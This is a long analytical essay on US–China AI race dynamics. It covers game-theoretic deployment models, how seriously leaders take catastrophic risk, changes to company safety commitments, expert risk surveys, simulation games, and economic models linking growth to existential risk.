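I find the link between prize and danger plausible, but the conclusion holds only if leaders notice it. Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand what superintelligence could do for their military power. A government can understand that and still trust its own engineers to control the system, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

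### Why a shared disaster might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even leaders who see the danger clearly would race. In Tan's scenario, two countries have almost finished their systems, and each has to decide whether to deploy or let the other go first. Suppose a country loses 10 by deploying, a working system is worth 100 to the country that deploys it and nothing to the other, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 1,000.

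The country that deploys can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. If it waits and its rival deploys, it faces the same risk of disaster without any chance of the prize, and can expect −200. So it deploys, although both countries would be better off, at zero, if neither did. If the disaster were ten times worse, the country could expect −1,930 by deploying and −2,000 by waiting. It would still gain 70 by deploying, because the disaster is equally likely and equally bad whether it deploys or waits. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and this range widens as the disaster gets worse.

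The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first country doesn't. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes the end of a race already under way. In a RAND model of the choice before a race begins, by contrast, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

The answer in this example changes if the rival might also hold back. The country then loses 200 by waiting only if the rival deploys. It would do better to wait if it saw more than a 35% chance that the rival would also wait permanently. If the disaster were ten times worse, a 3.5% chance would be enough. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal as long as the rival's decision is still open.

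Fear of a disaster can also make countries speed up. Suppose each country thinks its own system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. Letting the rival go first now means an expected loss of 300, and the gain from deploying rises from 70 to 170. If the disaster is ten times worse, the gain is 1,070. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". Both countries can have it at once, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the faster they go. To slow down, leaders have to believe that their own system is dangerous, not just their rival's.

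Reducing the winner's prize would help in Tan's model, as it does in the one by Roussel and colleagues, but the reduction might have to be large. In the example, the loser would have to get about 49% of the value of a working system for neither country to have a reason to deploy too early.

The two models make largely the same predictions about how the gap between rivals affects their behavior. A leader that knows it is far ahead can wait without losing its lead. A laggard that sees the leader close to finishing may deploy an unsafe system out of desperation. Public statements by American and Chinese leaders suggest that China is more willing to slow down than the United States, although the models would predict the reverse because American AI systems are months ahead of Chinese ones.

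### Do leaders believe the danger is large?

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at the White House on September 24, 2026. It was the first time they jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump has argued for unfettered development to preserve the American lead. He had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he would keep opposing guardrails.

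Xi's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's official account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase describes people using AI badly, not a system that nobody can stop. A country that is behind also has a reason to favour limits on AI even if it doesn't fear a catastrophe, since limits might help it catch up.

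The American position is less dismissive than Trump's posts. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that AI topped the summit agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks. The summit produced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they planned to share testing methods. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions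 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. They involve little sacrifice, and a government would take them even if it thought the danger was real but modest. They are therefore poor evidence that either leader thinks losing control would be as bad as the models require for rivals to slow down.

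Leaders may also doubt that superintelligence could bring them a decisive victory. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see little concern in the Trump administration about whether such a system would share human aims, and few public signs that China is trying to build one first. If both governments are sceptical, they have much less reason to race, and models of a winner-takes-all race do not yet describe them. The worry is that they will come to believe superintelligence could bring victory before they believe it is dangerous. Signs of very rapid progress could have this effect, because they could convince governments of the system's power without telling them much about its risks.

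Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. That evidence includes an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's order that developers share safety test results, and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain.

The strongest recent change has been among AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for pacing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed a statement in favour of developing tools for pacing. These people know the technology well. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.

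Many Americans share the concern. In a Future of Life Institute poll from October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, and in a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite no comparable polls from China. The American polls also don't show whether voters would support slowing down alone. It is easier to favor waiting for safe superintelligence if everyone waits, and a voter might answer differently if asked whether the United States should hold back while China went ahead.

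## Has rivalry between the United States and China made AI development faster or less careful?

Rivalry with China has so far had its clearest effect on American policy. Politicians have delayed or opposed safety rules and publicly cited China as the reason. AI companies have also loosened some of their own safety promises, but they seem to have been worried mostly about other American companies. It is harder to tell whether the rivalry has sped up development, because private investors pay for most of the work and the two governments don't seem to want the same thing from it.

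### What each government wants

The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The comparison below draws on Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* and an article in The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy.

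| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | AI Action Plan (2025) | AI+ Initiative (2025) and 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) |
| Stated aim | Global dominance, through wide use of American technology | Economic growth and relief of demographic problems, through wide use of AI in industry |
| AGI | Officials disagree about whether it is near | Absent from AI+, while the five-year plan promises to "explore development paths" |
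| Main measures | Fewer rules, faster building of data centres, more military purchasing | More computing power and data for companies, support for adoption |

Despite the talk of "dominance", the American and Chinese plans have aims in common. Both governments want industry to use AI widely and other countries to use their technology. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". The two countries are competing for customers and influence, and neither can win that competition quickly.

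Officials under President Biden had been closer to racing in the strict sense. Transformer reports that several of them thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and might give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. This belief was part of why they restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

The biggest difference between the two countries is in their companies. American firms are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of reaching AGI. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI too, but Chinese scientists disagree more about how to do it. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks a true AGI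 would need a body to act on the physical world.

### Is the race real?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) that China is not in the race that Americans describe. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They also see no sign of a major state investment like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it. In a later work, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

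Published plans are limited evidence, because a government that wanted to surprise its rival would leave its real aim out of them. How China uses its chips is stronger evidence. A serious state programme to build AGI would need central control of the country's computing power, and Transformer finds no concerted move to establish it.

China's low spending is more ambiguous, because China may not want to race or may not be able to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on AGI would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have less money and fewer advanced chips. If only a lack of chips is holding China back, it might start racing once it has them. Alibaba's $53 billion roadmap to superintelligence suggests that at least one large company would like to race.

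The sceptical case also has fewer independent sources than it seems to, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article with Loke and the research paper that much of Transformer's account is based on.

Other scholars accept that the countries are competing but object to calling it an arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), prefer "geopolitical innovation race" for the competition between the United States, China and the European Union. They draw on PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*. According to a summary of that study, governments mix economic and security interests with a desire for status, and they see innovation itself as contributing to national security. The study also finds opportunities for cross-border cooperation that governments rarely use.

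It is also unclear whether anyone can win. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. In 2025, the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. These figures are good evidence against a lasting monopoly in today's market, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI systems rapidly improve one another, which is what people who fear a decisive lead have in mind.

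Some arguments that the contest is real don't depend on superintelligence. In *AI and Global Security* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson sees "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, expect AI to change the balance of power by affecting deterrence, national resources and governments' understanding of events. OpenAI benefits if governments believe this, but the argument doesn't require superintelligence. Rivals will care who is ahead even if AI makes armies and economies only somewhat stronger each year.

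The contest could also become real even if it began with a misunderstanding. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a spiral in which the United States restricts Chinese AI development more and more aggressively, and "a cornered China" responds by looking for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

The evidence suggests that the two states are competing hard over AI, but that China's government is not visibly racing to superintelligence. The American government talks about a race more than it acts as if it is in one. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

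### A race that began with a wrong estimate

A country can start a race by overestimating its rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American intelligence officials thought the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles America built in response, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs then helped show that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles.

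The United States kept building even after learning this. The Soviet Union responded with its own build-up, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. The gap Kennedy had warned about became real, partly because Americans had acted on the false belief that it already existed.

Some of the most alarming claims about Chinese AI have come from people with a financial interest in making them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United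 States. Private investment is higher in the United States, although that comparison leaves out state money. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

An error as large as the one about missiles is less likely with AI capabilities, because anyone can test the models that companies release. Governments could more easily be wrong about each other's aims, which can't be observed directly. What one government says could also change the other's aims. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This suggests that believing there is a race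 could help to cause one, though it is only one person's remark.

### Has the rivalry made development faster?

Fear of China has brought some public money into American AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after officials and contractors had spent years warning about Chinese progress. But $1.8 billion is less than 1% of the $285.9 billion in annual private investment that Stanford's AI Index reports for the United States. Even without a Chinese rival, American companies would have strong commercial reasons to compete.

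The government may have had more influence by removing obstacles. It has cited the race as a reason to approve data centres faster and to discourage states from regulating AI. The idea of a race may also attract private money. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay on the need to stay ahead of China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund holds more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Some of its investors may expect AI to be profitable, so the fund's size doesn't show how much of the money was invested out of fear of China.

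Rivalry has probably made frontier AI development in the United States somewhat faster. It has also slowed development in China, where American chip controls have delayed new models and forced developers to do more with less computing power. Its overall effect on the world's pace is therefore unclear.

### Safety promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust those requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI wants the option of responding to a less careful rival, but not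 that it has used that option.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Either could explain the shorter tests, so it would be more useful to know whether the company now misses problems it used to find.

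Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, the company had promised to pause development if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. It dropped the promise in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

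Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a company statement that also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

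Competition was not the only reason. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement. RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", so Anthropic would have struggled to keep that part of its promise even without rivals.

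The new policy is less strict about pausing, but it requires more disclosure. Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. Some of the policy's other commitments apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations. These commitments work like a player's strategy in a trust dilemma, which is to hold back if the others do.

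Competition between companies has sometimes raised standards too. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require leading developers to have such frameworks.

### Which rivals did the companies mean?

OpenAI's clause applies to any leading developer, whatever its nationality. Anthropic doesn't mention China in its announcement, although it complains that American policy has shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". Judging only by the stated reasons, both changes look mainly commercial.

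The gap between the countries also suggests that American companies have more reason to worry about each other than about China. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, while the leading American companies are much closer to one another. If Anthropic paused for three months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. China would become the main worry only if every American company paused at once, for long enough for China to catch up.

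This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of rivalry apart. A company that mainly fears its domestic competitors should welcome a rule that slows all of them equally, while one that mainly fears China should oppose the rule unless it also binds China. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a coordinated slowdown, which better fits a fear of domestic competitors. The test is imperfect, since a company that is already ahead may also like a rule that preserves its lead, and a company risks little by supporting a slowdown that the president is certain to refuse.

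### The China argument against regulation

Trump refused a slowdown. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees leadership in AI as central to competition with China and wants minimal regulation to keep it. This is the clearest case of national rivalry hindering restraint, because the main commercial rivals had said they were willing to slow down. But Trump and his allies also dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving, and someone who believed that would reject a slowdown even if China had no AI industry.

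Four months earlier, on May 21, Trump had called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the central measure as "a voluntary framework" for companies to show new models to the government before release. Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quotes Trump, who said the United States was leading China and everybody else, as saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

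There were other explanations for the postponement. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites reports that prominent technology leaders had questioned parts of the order. By June 2, Trump had signed an order after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

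The competition with China can't have changed much in those twelve days, so it can't by itself explain both decisions. If Trump objected to particular wording, comparing the two drafts would show whether the changes were related to China. If the changes mostly reduced the burden on companies, lobbying would be the better explanation. Either way, the delay was short, and the United States had more testing before release afterward than it did in May.

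California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test the safety of powerful models before releasing them. Opponents warned on a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. There is no good evidence that the China argument decided the outcome. California has since passed a narrower AI safety law, despite the same rivalry with China.

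Members of Congress routinely argue that regulation would hold the United States back in its AI race with China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites his remark as an example of politicians treating regulation as a handicap in the race. Vice President JD Vance has gone further and warned that if America pauses for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

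Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made the most direct statement about accepting danger for the sake of speed when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes "alignment" here to mean alignment between humans and AI. On that reading, Hegseth was giving up some safety for a better chance of winning, as the teams in the race models do. Commercial rivalry is a poor explanation, because the Pentagon has no market share to defend. But the order concerns how the military uses AI, and doesn't show that any laboratory has become less careful in building it.

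People who cite China may believe what they say and also benefit from saying it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data. In 2018, while facing questions about Facebook's handling of user data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

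A better test of sincerity is whether people support measures against China that would cost them money. Nvidia says it wants America to win, but it opposes export controls on the chips it sells. That looks like self-interest, although Sacks, the White House adviser, agreed with Nvidia for a reason consistent with wanting America to win. He thought Chinese AI running on American chips was better than a China that had learned to make its own. Anthropic supports the controls, but it sells no chips, so we can infer little about its motives from that support.

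National and commercial rivalry can also reinforce each other. Companies say that they can't slow down alone and need a rule that binds their competitors. The government says that such a rule would help China. Without the rule, each company is held only to the promises it can keep without falling behind, and Anthropic gave the "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for weakening its own promise. So rivalry with China may have made American laboratories less careful mainly by discouraging Congress from passing laws. This is plausible but hard to prove, since Congress is also slow to regulate many industries in which China is not a competitor.

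### What experts expect from competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each expert judged severity only for risks within their own expertise, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

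One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. If governments and companies take no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6% on average, with a margin of error from 12.0% to 21.6%.

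The experts also considered a world in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimate for competition fell by more than half, and the other two by less than half. Saeri and colleagues caution that the larger risks had more room to fall, but that can't explain why the estimate for competition fell by the greatest proportion. The experts seem to think ordinary policy can do a lot to reduce racing. The survey didn't specify the policies, though, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a reporting rule.

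These numbers are opinions about the future, so they don't show that competition has already caused harm. People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and 79% of this group came from Europe or North America. A $100 billion loss is also a much lower threshold than a permanent loss of control. The most important limitation here is that the definition combines companies and states, so the answers don't separate worry about rivalry between OpenAI and Google from worry about rivalry between the United States and China.

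When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competition was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%. Experts may see racing more as a cause of other dangers than as a danger in itself. Many of their written comments support this, describing race pressure as making the most severe risks worse.

### What happens in simulated races

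Role-playing games can show how people might behave in a race between states that has not happened yet. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes lessons from running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop AI.

In many games, players put great effort into safety and still failed because states that had fallen behind started a conflict. These states feared that the winner would permanently impose its power and values on them. Careful engineering by the leader did not help, because the danger came from what its rival expected to lose. Katzke and Futerman predict this kind of preventive attack from theory, and the players chose it without being told to follow a model.

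Players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize making AI systems safe, so in games that China won, the players had often reduced the risk of losing control as far as they could. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, became more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years. They would want an agreement that protected the independence of Western states, but they consider even a defeat on those terms far better than a global catastrophe.

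The games are more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are. The organisers report that things happened "often" or "frequently", and they set how quickly AI improves and what a country gains by winning. If they make the prize decisive, losing players have a reason to attack that real governments may not have. Someone playing China also acts on their own idea of what Chinese leaders want, and players don't face the destruction of a real war. The organisers could learn more about what makes the losing side attack by running a series of games that vary only the size of the prize, or that let only some players see their rivals' progress.

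## What do economic models say about growth and catastrophic risk?

Economic models give good reason to expect people to spend more on avoiding catastrophe as they get richer, but much weaker reason to expect rich rivals to stop racing, because most of them assume a single planner decides for everyone. The best-known version of the argument that growth reduces risk comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who developed it five years before he urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. In an article for Works in Progress, which he excerpts on his website in *The Risks of Stagnation*, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

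### Why richer people should pay more to stay alive

Economists use a utility function to describe how much people gain from what they consume. A common one is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption in a year, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. The curvature, γ (gamma), sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes ū + log c.)

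Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If γ is 2 and average American consumption today counts as 1, then ū has to be 7 to match that estimate. The formula then gives these values for richer people:

| Consumption | Utility of a year of life | Value of that year, in years of the person's own consumption |
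|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 27 |

The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to utility, the second adds only 0.25, and no amount can raise utility above 7. But death still takes away all of a person's utility, so survival becomes more valuable compared with consumption as people get richer. Someone twice as rich should be willing to give up about twice as large a share of their income for the same small cut in their risk of death.

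If γ is 1, doubling consumption raises the value of a year only from 6 to 6.7, and utility has no upper limit. Most estimates, which come from how people work, save and invest, put γ above 1.

### How risk could rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a rewritten version of Aschenbrenner's original paper, imagine a planner who chooses for all of humanity. Technology, A, grows at a steady rate and sets the most that people could consume. The planner decides what share of this, x, they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for protection or by doing without dangerous products. The hazard, here the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, is

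hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

At first people are poor, so an extra dollar matters a great deal and the future they could lose is worth less to them. The planner lets them consume everything, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, consumption matters less at the margin and the future becomes more valuable. Eventually a small sacrifice is worth more in added safety than it costs, and the planner starts to reduce x. From then on, the planner keeps the cost of giving up another 1% of consumption equal to the benefit of the added safety, which means that

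hazard = c^(1−γ) / (β × value of the future)

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does the value of the future. The hazard therefore falls in the long run as consumption grows. If γ is 2, it halves each time consumption doubles. The result is an inverted U, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

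Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving for 10,000. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year but halved every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be 87%. In this model, the hazard falls fast enough only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1, the hazard falls too slowly, and if γ is below 1, it never approaches zero. In both cases, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

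With a γ of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1% today, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving. Skipping ten years of technological progress ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people avoid ten dangerous years.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) starts from the same γ and the same hazard but finds a survival chance of only 19.3%, because the hazard keeps rising for much longer in that version. Neither number is a forecast. In the 2019 model, 30 years of faster population growth makes the economy permanently larger and raises the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. A temporary boom followed by a slump lowers it slightly, because people face the extra danger without becoming permanently richer.

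### When no amount of safety spending is enough

The 2019 model has separate industries for consumption, C, and safety, H, each with its own workers and scientists. The hazard is

hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

If the consumption and safety industries both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, it rises by 7%. Society can reverse the rise by moving people from consumption to safety. But if ε is large enough compared with β, the hazard keeps rising even when nearly everyone works on safety, and a catastrophe is then certain whether or not the economy grows.

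Aschenbrenner considered this case "surprisingly possible". If research gets harder as quickly as some studies suggest, it only requires ε to be more than one and a half times β. The 2024 version no longer relies on population growth, but it has a similar condition. Growth can prevent catastrophe only if safety spending is effective enough to lower the hazard without people consuming less.

There is little evidence on which case applies to AI. Aschenbrenner could not find good data even on how much the world spends on safety. Past data might also be misleading, because the formula keeps ε and β fixed, but safety methods that barely work today could become much more effective, and people could switch to safer products without consuming less.

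### When does faster growth help?

State risk builds up with time, so faster progress can reduce it. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage that lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. If progress stops partway through, the annual risk stays at 0.2%, and the chance of catastrophe over 500 years is 63%.

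Transition risk comes from the steps to more powerful technology. If there are ten steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is again about 10%, whether people take them over 50 years or 25. People can reduce this risk only by never taking the later steps or by making each step safer.

Rushing could also make each step more dangerous. The next table assumes that doubling the speed of progress halves the total state risk but doubles the total transition risk. Each cell adds the state risk to the transition risk, using invented numbers:

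| Speed of progress | Mostly state risk | Mostly transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 16% + 1% = 17% | 4% + 4% = 8% |
| Normal | 8% + 2% = 10% | 2% + 8% = 10% |
| Double | 4% + 4% = 8% | 1% + 16% = 17% |

So the same model can favour speeding up or slowing down. In the latest revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that growth can be too fast if rushing makes each step riskier, but add that the safest rate is above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". A positive rate can still be slower than today's, as in the right-hand column, where half speed is safer than normal speed.

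Good policy makes fast progress less dangerous, because a planner spends more on safety when the hazard is higher. Without safety spending, doubling the speed of progress raises the total transition risk if it more than doubles the yearly hazard. In the 2024 model, if β and γ are both 2 and the planner is spending on safety, the yearly hazard would have to rise more than eightfold for the doubling to raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

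AI carries both state risks and transition risks. A model that helps terrorists design a virus is a state risk, because the danger lasts for as long as they can use it. Building the first system that its developers can't control is a transition risk, and developers who rush have less time to test it. Since loss of control is largely a transition risk, the argument for faster growth is weaker for AI than for existing dangers such as nuclear weapons.

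The model also assumes that every technology speeds up equally, but an AI race speeds up only AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. Faster progress then raises the risk, and fast enough progress makes a catastrophe certain. AI could resemble this example if safety research takes time no matter how much developers spend. A country could get richer by building more houses or curing more diseases without making AI more dangerous, but the American and Chinese governments both expect much of their future growth to come from AI.

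*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws the more cautious lesson from these models that, other things being equal, safety should get more weight than faster growth, because societies should care more about safety as they get richer.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In the first version of the model, consumption grows by 10% a year while people use advanced AI, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should continue until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption.

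If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, with consumption growing 55-fold and a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

In the second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the technology. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and if it brings unlimited consumption immediately:

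| | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
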